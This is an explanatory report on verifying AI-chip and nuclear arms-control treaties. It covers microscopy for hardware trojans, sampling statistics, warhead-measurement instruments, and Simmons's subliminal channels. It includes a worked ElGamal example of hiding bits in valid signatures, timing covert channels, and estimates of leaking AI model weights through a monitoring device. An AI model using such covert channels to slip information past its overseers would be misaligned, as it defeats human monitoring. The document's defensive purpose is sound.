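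Engineers can sometimes go further than a ranking and prove mathematically that a design does what its specification requires and nothing else, but only if the specification covers every permitted behaviour. This is realistic for a device that only computes fingerprints and signs them. It is much harder for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, and the design's owner would be reluctant to hand over the design files.

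An examiner also can't tell from a clean design file what the foundry did with it, so somebody has to look at the chip itself.

### Photographing the transistors

The most thorough established method is to open the package, remove material until the circuits are visible, and photograph them with an electron microscope. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four complete chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

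Moos had designed the chips as a doctoral student, so the researchers had the original files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, they could not alter finished chips, so the red team altered the files instead. The blue team then had to find where the chips and files differed.

Each chip differed from the file at ten random positions. At four of them, the chip had a working cell where the file showed filler, a blank cell that only takes up space. This imitated a saboteur adding circuits. At the other six, the chip had a different type of cell from the one in the file. The 40 differences were spread among 3.4 million cells.

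The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the bottom layer, which contains the cells. Imaging the 65-nanometre chip alone took 4,225 pictures, which software stitched together and lined up with the design. Vias show up as bright dots, and filler cells have none, so bright dots where the design had a filler cell revealed an added cell. To find replaced cells, the software compared each cell with a reference picture of its supposed type.

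| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

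The blue team found 37 of the 40 differences, including every added cell. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for people to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. At 28 nanometres, one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells.

Dorschel and colleagues ran a new detection method on the same pictures in 2026 and found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team missed. Their software compares the positions of the vias and flags a cell if another type fits it better than the type in the file. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres and from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres. At 65 nanometres they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misidentified bright flaws in the pictures as vias. The researchers recommend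 using both methods together. Everything ran on a laptop, and the slowest step took 20 hours.

So better software recovered detail that had seemed lost at small sizes. It could not help with cell types that have identical via patterns, which the red team's random choices had happened to avoid. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between the most similar cells in the 28-nanometre library, their method missed a large share of the swaps within the five identical pairs but was much more reliable for the other pairs. Photographing the lowest layer of wiring as well would expose some swaps, but not those between cells whose contacts are in the same places. Microscopy that shows dopants might distinguish those cells, but it would cost much more.

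Pictures of the bottom layer also don't show the wiring above it. To check the wiring, an examiner has to photograph and remove the layers one at a time.

Imaging time depends heavily on how much detail the examiner wants. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives times for a 130-nanometre chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres. They range from under a minute for a coarse picture to almost 31 days at the finest settings.

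A leading AI processor is far bigger. The main piece of silicon in the H100 covers about 800 square millimetres. At the blue team's pace on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to photograph a single layer of it. A hundred microscopes could finish in under two weeks. A large state could afford that many, although Steffen Becker, a co-author of the 2023 study, told the trade fair COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. But the H100's features are much smaller than 28 nanometres and would need finer pictures, which take longer. Each layer of wiring would add more time, and the process would destroy the chip.

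### Infrared and X-rays

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can look through the back of a chip at the circuits without removing them. The owner can then use the same chip that the examiner inspected. But infrared wavelengths are much longer than the features of a modern transistor, so fine details blur together. An infrared picture could reveal a large block of extra circuits, but probably not one swapped cell on a 28-nanometre chip.

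Even with sharper optics, the examiner would have to scan a large area in tiny steps. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimates that a conventional laser-scanning microscope would need from several hours to tens of days to record a whole chip at the scale of its smallest features. Dorschel and colleagues cite proposals for designers to build tiny optical markers into cells so that each type looks different in infrared light. An examiner could then identify cells without seeing their transistors.

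X-rays have much shorter wavelengths and can show far more. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes a method that records how X-rays scatter from a chip at many angles and reconstructs its wiring in three dimensions. The earliest version mapped part of a 22-nanometre Intel processor. It worked only on a pillar 10 micrometres wide cut from the chip, according to BINUS University's *X-Ray Tech Lays Chip Secrets Bare* (2019). By 2019 the team had a version that did not require cutting out a sample.

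The published pictures from this technique show wiring, which a dopant trojan leaves unchanged, so Levi and Aeppli go too far in saying that no hardware trojan can hide from it. The method also needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, so nobody could use it to check millions of AI chips. A treaty might involve only a few hundred small verification chips, though, and taking those to an accelerator that both sides can watch is conceivable.

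### What does a clean sample prove?

Harack and colleagues emphasise two limits on inspecting advanced chips. Complete imaging destroys the chip, so a state cannot use a chip it has fully imaged. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking dozens apart and finding nothing wrong doesn't guarantee that the next one is clean.

Testing a sample of chips can still make sabotage risky. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose intensively testing about one in a thousand of the rule-checking processors described earlier. Testers would feed them unexpected inputs, check that they disable themselves when tampered with, and compare detailed images of some of the processors with the design.

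Suppose testers select each device with probability *p*, and a saboteur has altered *n* devices. The chance of testing at least one has the same form as the earlier formula for sampling traffic records:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1/1000 and *n* = 1000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. (Aarne and Petrie give the right figure, but their footnote describes the formula as the chance of testing none.)

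| Altered devices | Testing 1 in 1,000 | Testing 1 in 10 | Testing 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even the smallest of these samples would almost certainly expose a saboteur who altered enough AI chips to shut down half of a large data centre, but a saboteur who needs only one altered device has a 99.9 percent chance of going undetected in the same sample. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a single altered device inside the protected boundary around a group of AI chips might give an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data.

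The table's figures hold only if testers always recognise an altered device. If they recognise it with probability *d*, the chance of catching the sabotage falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. The blue team found half of the replaced cells at 28 nanometres. With *d* = 1/2, the 63 percent becomes 39 percent. Some trojans will show up only under the microscope, and Aarne and Petrie would allow testers to save money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If testers imaged one in ten and 1,000 devices had such a trojan, the chance of catching the sabotage would be 9.5 percent.

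Each thorough test destroys a device, whereas an inspector sampling the fingerprints of a data centre's traffic can run extra tests at little expense. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single altered device, the parties would have to destroy 95 of every 100 they bought. This is absurd for AI chips that cost $30,000 each, but not for small chips that cost a few dollars.

Buying more chips than needed also lets the states take some apart at random. Suppose two states order 2,000 identical small chips, install 100 at random and take apart 200 of the others, also at random. If a saboteur has altered one chip, it has a 5 percent chance of being installed and a 10 percent chance of being imaged under a microscope. Altering 20 chips would raise the chance that at least one is installed to about 64 percent, but it would also raise the chance that at least one is imaged to 88 percent. Imaging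 all 200 chips, at 36 hours each, would take one microscope 300 days.

The arithmetic holds only if the saboteur has to act before the draw, and if the draw is random and neither side can predict it. Sampling makes it harder to plant a bad chip at the factory, but it won't detect one swapped in after the parties have chosen their chips, so the parties still have to guard the chosen chips.

### Designing a chip for inspection

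An old, large and simple chip is easier to check at almost every step. Having fewer gates gives engineers a better chance of proving that the design does nothing extra, and it makes a trojan of a given size stand out more in power measurements. Larger features make images of the chip clearer, and the blue team found every change in chips made at 40 nanometres and above. Harack and colleagues say that examiners can reliably image chips with a single layer and much larger features than today's. Some designers of instruments for checking nuclear warheads chose decades-old processors for similar reasons.

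Chips that are easier to inspect tend to perform worse. Each new generation of manufacturing has made chips faster and more efficient by packing in more and smaller parts, which also makes them harder to inspect. Harack and colleagues expect the loss of performance to be greatest for AI chips and the networking hardware that connects them, because those have gained the most from recent advances. An AI chip simple enough to check might be too slow for anyone to want.

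A device that only computes and signs fingerprints does simpler work, but it has to handle heavy traffic. If an older chip could process one gigabyte per second, a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would need a hundred of them working in parallel. Somebody could have altered any of the extra chips, which would offset some of the benefit of using chips that are easier to inspect. A device at the edge of the data centre would need fewer chips, because less traffic passes there than between the servers inside.

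The choice of cells matters as well as feature size. Dorschel and colleagues want manufacturers to ensure that no two types of cell have the same via pattern. Until then, designers of a verification chip can leave out cells that share a pattern. The researchers recommend starting with strict control over who can change the design files, then running routine electrical tests on finished chips, and paying for electron microscopy where the stakes justify it.

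Steffen Becker said that the 2023 method was worth its cost only when there was already a concrete suspicion. That is sensible advice for an ordinary company, but a treaty party would have a standing reason for suspicion and would need to check a few hundred small chips instead of millions of large ones.

None of this makes a leading AI chip trustworthy. Harack and colleagues conclude that either such chips must stay outside the part of the verification system that both sides need to trust, or the two sides must cooperate in making them. Inspectors could then see things that no later examination could establish, but chip companies and their governments would resist cooperation because the inspectors might also learn the trade secrets that keep those companies ahead.

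## Why is it hard for one instrument to satisfy both sides?

Decades before anyone proposed to monitor AI chips, nuclear arms controllers needed instruments that two rivals could both trust, and they have a separate name for each side's task. Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that an instrument works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. Certification is how the host gains confidence that the instrument is safe to use near its weapons and doesn't store or transmit secrets. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the terms this way in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, and warn that "authentication" in computer security usually means checking a user's identity.

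The host's and the inspector's checks interfere with each other. To certify an instrument, the host wants to open it, preferably in its own laboratory without foreigners present, but this also gives the host its best opportunity to alter the instrument. The inspector would then want to re-examine it, but by that time it may have recorded secret information.

### Who had the instrument last?

New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, let inspectors supply their own neutron detectors. The inspecting country had to send the equipment, or copies of it, to the host 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining the detectors the inspectors would use, and could take them partly apart while the inspectors watched. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in a building the host controlled.

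The inspectors checked the detector by holding a radioactive source near it to see whether the count rose. They did little or nothing to test the counter's software for tampering. The detectors had a simple job, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Vavrek and colleagues expect that measuring warheads directly would require much stricter authentication, which they call an open problem.

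Even if each side can examine the instrument alone for as long as it likes, one side has to go last. If that is the host, the inspector can't rule out a late alteration. Giving the inspector another turn leaves the host with the same doubt, and adding more turns only changes which side has it. Who built the instrument also matters, as the table shows.

| Who supplies it | What the inspector fears | What the host fears | Why a check causes new trouble |
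|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The host designed it to give false results | Little, until the inspector asks to open it | After use, it may contain the host's secrets |
| Inspector | The host altered it during certification or storage | It records or transmits secrets | A host that examines it alone can alter it |
| Both together | The host swapped parts or software after the joint work ended | The inspector's engineers know its weak points | Both sides must watch every later step |

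Philippe, Glaser and colleagues doubt that joint development is enough, although it looks like the fairest choice. In their paper in INMM's workshop proceedings, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), they expect that the host would still supply the parts and load the software. Nothing could stop the host's engineers from secretly developing an altered version of an instrument they had helped to design. Once the instrument had measured a classified object, the host would generally not let the inspector examine the instrument again.

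That last restriction is a problem for the test that Vavrek and colleagues propose. Before handing over a radiation detector, the inspector runs it with a secret series of random settings and records the results. After the host returns it, the inspector repeats the series and compares each pair of results. A detector sorts gamma rays by energy into *J* channels. If *p*ⱼ and *p*′ⱼ are the first and second counts in channel *j*, the inspector calculates

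(1/*J*) Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *p*′ⱼ)² / (*p*ⱼ + *p*′ⱼ).

A value near 1 means that the counts differ about as much as chance would make them differ. A much larger value suggests tampering.

The researchers tried the test on a detector with 1,024 channels and two kinds of malicious software. One duplicated a tenth of the recorded gamma rays during inspection hours, so that a weapon missing a tenth of its material would seem complete. The software replaced functions in a widely used programming library and left the instrument's own code unchanged. A hash of that code would therefore not have revealed the attack, but the random settings exposed both kinds of software.

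A host that knew about the test could use a rarer trigger, such as the 64-bit number in the earlier example, or make the malicious software erase itself after the measurement. Vavrek and colleagues would counter self-erasing software by also running the series before the measurement, if the treaty allowed it. But the final comparison requires the host to return the instrument, and a host that fears for its secrets has good reason to refuse.

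### A seismic station that its host could read

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons worked on a similar conflict at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab. A treaty banning all nuclear tests would have needed seismic stations on each side's territory to detect underground explosions. Burying and sealing the sensors would make them hard to reach, but their data would still have to travel through the host's country. The inspector needed to know that nobody had replaced the record of an explosion with a record of a quiet period. The host wanted to read every message to check that the station wasn't also spying.

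Ordinary encryption could satisfy the inspector. The station adds an agreed pattern to each message and encrypts them together with a secret key it shares with the inspector. If someone alters the encrypted message, the decrypted result will almost certainly lack the pattern. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) gives an example with a 48-bit message and a pattern of 16 zeros, where a forger who guesses has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

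But the host can't read such a message without the key. If it gets the key in advance, it can also encrypt false messages. If it gets the key afterwards, it can check only what has already left the country, and a long message might have contained many secrets. Simmons concluded that no system with a single key could avoid this choice.

Public-key cryptography, invented in the 1970s, can let the host read the station's messages without being able to forge them. The station encrypts each message with its private key. Before any data flow, the host receives the matching public key, which decrypts the messages, so it can read each one before passing it on.

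The inspector's country built the station and might have kept a copy of its private key. It could then forge evidence of an explosion, and a host caught by genuine evidence could claim it was forged. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed chaining together two or more authentication systems, one from each party. Each party has to trust only its own system, and a forgery would require all the parties to collude. Simmons called this a "complete technical solution", but he assumed that the sensors were sound. A trojan in the sensor would defeat the scheme, because every party would be authenticating false data.

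American laboratories continued to develop the public-key approach. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended it for the international network that monitors nuclear tests. Hosts also continued to insist on reading everything. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) were developing a warhead-monitoring system in which the equipment signs its data and sends them to the host, which reviews them before forwarding them to the inspector.

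### The missile silos

A host that reads every message may still miss information hidden in them. In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

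The cryptography writer Klaus Schmeh retells the story in *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). Trucks would keep moving 100 missiles and some dummies between the silos. In each silo, a sealed box would sense whether a missile was present, and a Soviet-built module would authenticate the result. If more than 100 boxes reported a missile, the United States had broken the agreement. A reader of Schmeh's blog doubts this background because SALT II did not require such a cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wonders whether Simmons confused the Minuteman with the later MX. The flaw Simmons found does not depend on the type of missile.

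Simmons realised that if a message can have more than one valid signature, the device's choice between them can carry information. With two valid signatures, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1, and the host finds the correct message either way. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. It is a kind of covert channel, a hidden way of sending information through a link meant for something else.

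In 1983 Simmons presented the idea to other cryptographers as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and may forge some. They need to prove to each other that their letters are genuine, and the warden lets them add proofs that contain no readable secrets. They hide the escape plan in these proofs. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the puzzle was a ruse to interest academics in treaty verification, which was still classified.

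### Ten bits to find a silo

ElGamal signatures, a scheme from the 1980s, show how the trick works. This example uses small numbers, but real keys have hundreds of digits. The device's private key is 6, and its public key is 8, the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23.

To sign the message 9, the device picks a random number *r* and calculates *x*, the remainder when it divides 5^*r* by 23. It then finds a number *y* for which 6*x* + *ry* leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 22. The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it by confirming that 8^*x* × *x*^*y* and 5⁹ leave the same remainder, 11, when divided by 23.

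Suppose the device wants to leak a secret bit whose value is 1, and the receiver knows to look at the last binary digit of *x*. The device tries random numbers until that digit matches:

| Try | *r* | Signature (*x*, *y*) | Passes the check? | Last binary digit of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (10, 5) | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | (17, 15) | Yes | 1 |

The device discards the first signature and sends the second. With full-sized numbers, each try has about a one in two chance of matching the hidden bit, so hiding one bit takes two tries on average. Hiding *k* bits in one signature takes about 2^*k* tries. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, gives the example of ten bits, which take about a thousand tries.

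Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, enough to give every silo in the field its own number. A module that stored its silo's number could hide all ten bits in one answer, or one bit in each of ten answers. The second method would take about 20 tries in total. The Soviet Union could then have aimed at 100 silos instead of 1,000.

The American hosts could not have detected the hidden bits by checking signatures, because every signature the module sent would have been valid. They might have noticed if the same ten digits kept recurring, but the module could have prevented this by scrambling the bits with a key known only to its makers.

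A receiver who knows the device's private key can get much more hidden data from each signature. The device can use the hidden message itself as *r*, so it doesn't need to retry. In the example, someone who knows that the private key is 6 can calculate *r* = 7 from the signature (17, 15). By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could carry a couple of hundred hidden bits per signature.

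In *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)*, Simmons treated the shared key as a weakness, because a receiver who has it can also forge the sender's signatures. This weakness would not have reassured the host of a silo sensor, because the sensor's makers and the people receiving its hidden messages would have worked for the same government.

The problem also affected equipment that Sandia built for treaties. Its 1992 paper *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* describes a module based on the American government's new Digital Signature Standard. *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) then described hidden channels in that standard's algorithm. Some critics suspected that the standard's designers had deliberately made room for hidden messages. Anderson and colleagues found that the standard instead closes one channel that ElGamal signatures leave open.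 But a device can still send hidden messages by retrying its random numbers or sharing its private key.

### How can the host close the channel?

One remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. RSA has this property if the device prepares messages in a fixed way and its public key is properly formed. The host's normal check is then enough, because any other signature would fail it.

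The earlier safeguard against predictable numbers was to calculate *r* from the message and the private key, but this helps less here. Many different signatures on the same message are still valid, and the host can't confirm that the device followed the rule without having the private key. The host could request a second signature on the same message and compare the two, but a rigged device could store its first signature and repeat it.

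Another remedy is for the host to supply part of the randomness. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, gives the host the role of an "active warden" that takes part in making each signature:

1. The device chooses a random number and sends the host a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The host sends back a random number of its own.
3. The device multiplies the two, uses the product in its signature, and reveals its original number.
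4. The host checks that the device kept to its commitment, and then forwards the signed message.

The device had to commit to its number before it saw the host's, so it can't hide a secret in their product. The host still can't forge a signature, because it lacks the private key. Desmedt designed these steps for a scheme in which the random numbers can safely be made public. With ElGamal signatures, as with DSA, revealing the random number *r* would give away the private key, so any such remedy has to suit the particular scheme.

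According to Schmeh, the NSA thought Simmons's trick would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. Desmedt's method supports that view for the signatures, but it leaves other ways to leak information.

A device can stop halfway through to reject a product. Desmedt points out that the host would notice, so this is not strictly a subliminal channel. But stopping can still convey a bit, and it may look like an ordinary fault. The device's maker can also hide information in the public key. The key stays the same, so it can't hold much, but a badly formed RSA key could allow several valid signatures per message and reopen the channel. Desmedt would require the device's owner to prove that the key has the right form.

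The timing and strength of the signal can also carry hidden bits. A host can remove most of these bits by storing each message and sending a fresh copy on a fixed schedule.

The message itself could still carry hidden data. A silo's yes-or-no answer has no room for it, but a seismic record does, because it is a long series of measurements. Anderson and Petitcolas describe how to hide data in the last binary digits of sound samples, where listeners don't notice the change, and a seismic station could do the same with its measurements of ground movement. To detect this, the host would need to know exactly what the station should have measured.

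The United States never used the silo plan. According to Schmeh, Simmons blamed its high cost and not the hidden channel.

### What carries over to an AI data centre?

The last-access problem is worse for a device on a data centre's cables than for a treaty detector. The detector is on site for a few hours, while the device would stay in the host's building for years. The device would also handle readable customer data, so the host might refuse to let the inspector take it away for testing.

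Signatures can leak information in a data centre just as they could in a silo. With 200 hidden bits per signature, a device that signs once a second could leak a 256-bit encryption key in two seconds, but would need almost 1,300 years to leak a one-terabyte AI model. At a thousand signatures a second, leaking the model would take about 15 months. The device should therefore sign rarely, which is practical because one signature can cover a single fingerprint computed from millions of others. A device can also hide signals in its timing, and a fast network link gives it more chances to do so than a seismic station had.

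Fingerprints avoid the problem of noisy measurements. A device cannot hide secrets in a hash as long as it adds no random numbers of its own, and the host can check each fingerprint by recomputing it from stored traffic. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes giving the host a copy of everything the device sends to make this check possible. The inspector also benefits, because two devices from different makers must produce identical fingerprints from the same traffic, whereas two radiation detectors never agree exactly.

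Location also matters less for a data centre than for a silo. The host would have declared the data centre, so the ten bits that could reveal a silo's location would give the inspector no new information. The measured object isn't secret in the same way either. American law treats knowledge of nuclear weapons design as secret from the start, while two states could agree to let a guarded facility check samples of AI traffic.

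AI adds a difficulty that the silos did not have. The United States built its own missiles and had no reason to think they were helping the Soviet sensor. A Chinese data centre, however, may be full of American chips. If an American device monitored it, the chips could in principle hide data in the timing of ordinary traffic for the device to collect. A Chinese host would therefore have to consider the chips and the device together before certifying either.

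## What did instruments for checking warheads achieve?

The United States learned in the 1960s that it could not prove it had destroyed its warheads simply by letting foreigners watch. In the Cloudgap trials, officials studied whether inspectors could follow a dismantlement by eye and with radiation detectors. A 1969 report, quoted in FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, concluded that even the least intrusive inspections would reveal many classified details of the weapons' design.

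Laboratories later tried using information barriers, which combine hardware and procedures so that an instrument can measure something secret but show the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. Several teams have built one that works. But thirty years of research had not produced a barrier that a host would allow near its classified items and an inspector would also trust, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019).

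### From the plutonium to the light

The AVNG, a Russian-built instrument, checks plutonium in sealed canisters. According to *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, it tests whether a canister contains plutonium, whether there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with little plutonium-240, so a low ratio suggests weapon material.

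The host loads the canister and closes the door. The measurement then has four steps:

1. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays. Each isotope emits its own set of energies, so the record gives the proportions of the isotopes.
2. A second detector counts neutrons and notes how often several arrive together. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split by themselves and release neutrons in bursts, so the bursts indicate how much plutonium-240 is present.
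3. A computer combines the two results. If there are 231 grams of plutonium-240 and it makes up 6.6 percent of the plutonium, the total is 231 / 0.066 = 3,500 grams.
4. The computer compares the results with the agreed limits and turns on a green or red light for each question.

| Test source | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
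| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

The inspector sees only the lights. The gamma-ray record, the exact ratio and the exact mass stay inside the instrument, because an expert could use them to work out how the weapon was built.

A host could cheat at any of the four steps by loading a fake that gives off similar radiation, miscalibrating a detector, altering the program or connecting the green lights to a hidden switch. An inspector who helped build the instrument could hide a memory chip or a transmitter in it, or make the lights come on slightly sooner or later to signal a number. The AVNG stood in a room that blocked radio signals, which would stop a transmitter from sending data out but would not prevent signaling through the timing of the lights.

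MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, describes the protection as a series of shells around the secret, and notes that an inspector can hardly authenticate a shell that never opens. Designers therefore gave such instruments an open mode, in which the inspector can see the full data from known, unclassified material. In secure mode, the inspector sees only the indicator lights.

The weakness of this solution is that an instrument could be rigged to work properly in open mode but not in secure mode. Vavrek and colleagues mention a commercial precedent, Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

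### Los Alamos, August 2000

On August 16, 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory measured a real pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, for a delegation of Russian officials. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the scientists showed that the pit had the declared characteristics of weapon-grade plutonium without releasing classified information.

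The instrument checked six attributes: the presence of plutonium, its mass, its isotopic ratio, its age, its symmetry and the absence of oxide. A limit set close to the true value would reveal that value. The Americans chose 500 grams as the limit for mass because they had already declassified the fact that every American plutonium pit contains at least that much.

The Americans first measured two unclassified samples in open mode and then the pit in secure mode. The Russians then chose one of the unclassified samples to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the instrument would give the same answers. The Americans also showed that the system shut itself down when somebody tried to get past the barrier. Afterwards the visitors could examine the equipment up close.

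The demonstration was meant to show that a barrier could protect secrets and to convince the Russians that an inspector could fully authenticate an instrument with such a barrier. The Americans were satisfied enough with the protection to put a pit in front of the instrument.

In Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser recalls that a Russian inspector who saw an American test in the early 2000s said it had proved only that the Americans owned a green LED and a battery. Glaser does not identify the test. If it was the August 2000 test, the remark was a little harsh, because a light wired to a battery would have given wrong answers for the known samples. But Glaser agrees with the inspector's main point, that a state which owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green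 whenever it wants.

The equipment was also hard to check because there was so much of it. Kütt and Glaser describe four computers that collected the readings and a fifth that combined them. The next American version needed only one main computer, but it ran a version of Windows XP, which has far more code than any inspector could read. Nobody built the third version.

### The AVNG and the Trilateral Initiative

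The AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways for the agency to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. The IAEA employs people from many countries without nuclear weapons, so the two states had to keep weapon secrets from its inspectors. The three parties agreed provisionally on what the instrument should do and drafted a model agreement. The initiative ended after the politics changed in Washington and Moscow.

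Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov built an instrument called the AVNG under a contract with American laboratories and demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. Luke points out in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that the task was awkward because the instrument had to suit both a host and an inspector who might become adversaries.

The American observers stayed in a conference room outside the secure area, away from the machine, where they followed events by telephone and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was recent, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on the screen. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave. These checks would be less reassuring today because software can generate a convincing video in minutes.

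The AVNG showed the correct lights for every plutonium source the operators measured. They also measured an "imitator" made of other radioactive materials, which emitted neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays. When they opened a door during a secure measurement or cut the power, the machine shut down as designed.

The most informative test compared the AVNG's open and secure modes. A groove on each test canister marked its contents as unclassified, and the AVNG allowed open mode only if it detected the groove. A rigged machine could have used the same groove to determine when to give accurate results. On the third day, the operators measured the source with the 0.25 ratio in open mode, filled in the groove, and measured the source again in secure mode. This would have exposed a machine rigged to show three green lights for every classified item.

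A more careful cheat could have gone undetected, for example by using a switch that worked only after a certain date. The laboratories had also made a fourth source that would have been a difficult test, with 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both limits, but Kondratov and colleagues do not describe measuring it in the demonstration.

The AVNG's designers expected inspectors to combine several kinds of evidence. *AVNG authentication features* lists measurements of unclassified items, knowledge of the machine's design and a random order of measurements. These would make cheating harder, but the inspector would still need to know that the finished machine matched the design. The two governments also had no agreement under which to use the AVNG, and the demonstration completed the laboratories' contract.

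### Britain and Norway design one together

In 2007 Britain and Norway began jointly designing an information barrier. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Britain from sharing weapon secrets with Norway. Each country built a prototype from the same design, using standard commercial parts. A germanium detector sent data to an electronic unit, which showed a green or red light and then deleted the data.

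Norway and Britain tested both prototypes in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb and Britain playing the inspector. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. Both prototypes worked. But Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that the host supplied the equipment and nobody authenticated it during the exercise.

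The design did make authentication easier. The unit was modular, and before a measurement the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and could then take the removed one away to examine. After a measurement, the inspector could still take every module except the one that processed the data. That is the module a cheating host would most want to alter, and evidence of tampering would be freshest just after a measurement.

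In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, the host would not explain how its weapon containers were built or provide plans of the building. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether the host might fool the detector, for example with something hidden in the container. Even if they fully trusted the electronics, they could not be sure what the detector had measured.

The teams then adapted the barrier to plutonium. They tested it on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They wrote one version of the software in Ada, a high-level programming language, and another in assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions, to find out which was easier to authenticate. Ada is easier to read, but it needs a compiler, a separate program that translates it for the processor, and someone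 could tamper with that program.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) calls the result a research tool and warns that it would be difficult to use in real inspections. Its main finding is that an instrument cannot be designed in isolation, because what it must prove depends on the treaty, the building and everything else the inspectors are allowed to see. The partners still recommended joint design, and their experience with it is encouraging, but Britain and Norway are allies and had little reason to sabotage each other's prototypes. That limitation matters because, as Hoibraten notes in *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration* (2011), a barrier is only useful to the extent that the parties trust it.

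### A processor older than its purpose

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough for anyone to check. They built their barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, drawn its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

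The instrument uses the template method. Instead of checking a few attributes, it compares an item's gamma rays with those of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. This is harder to fool, because a lump of plutonium that was never in a warhead could pass an attribute test. The program sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into 12 energy ranges. If *M*ᵢ is the count in range *i* for the inspected item and *T*ᵢ is the count for the template, it calculates

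χ² = Σᵢ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ.

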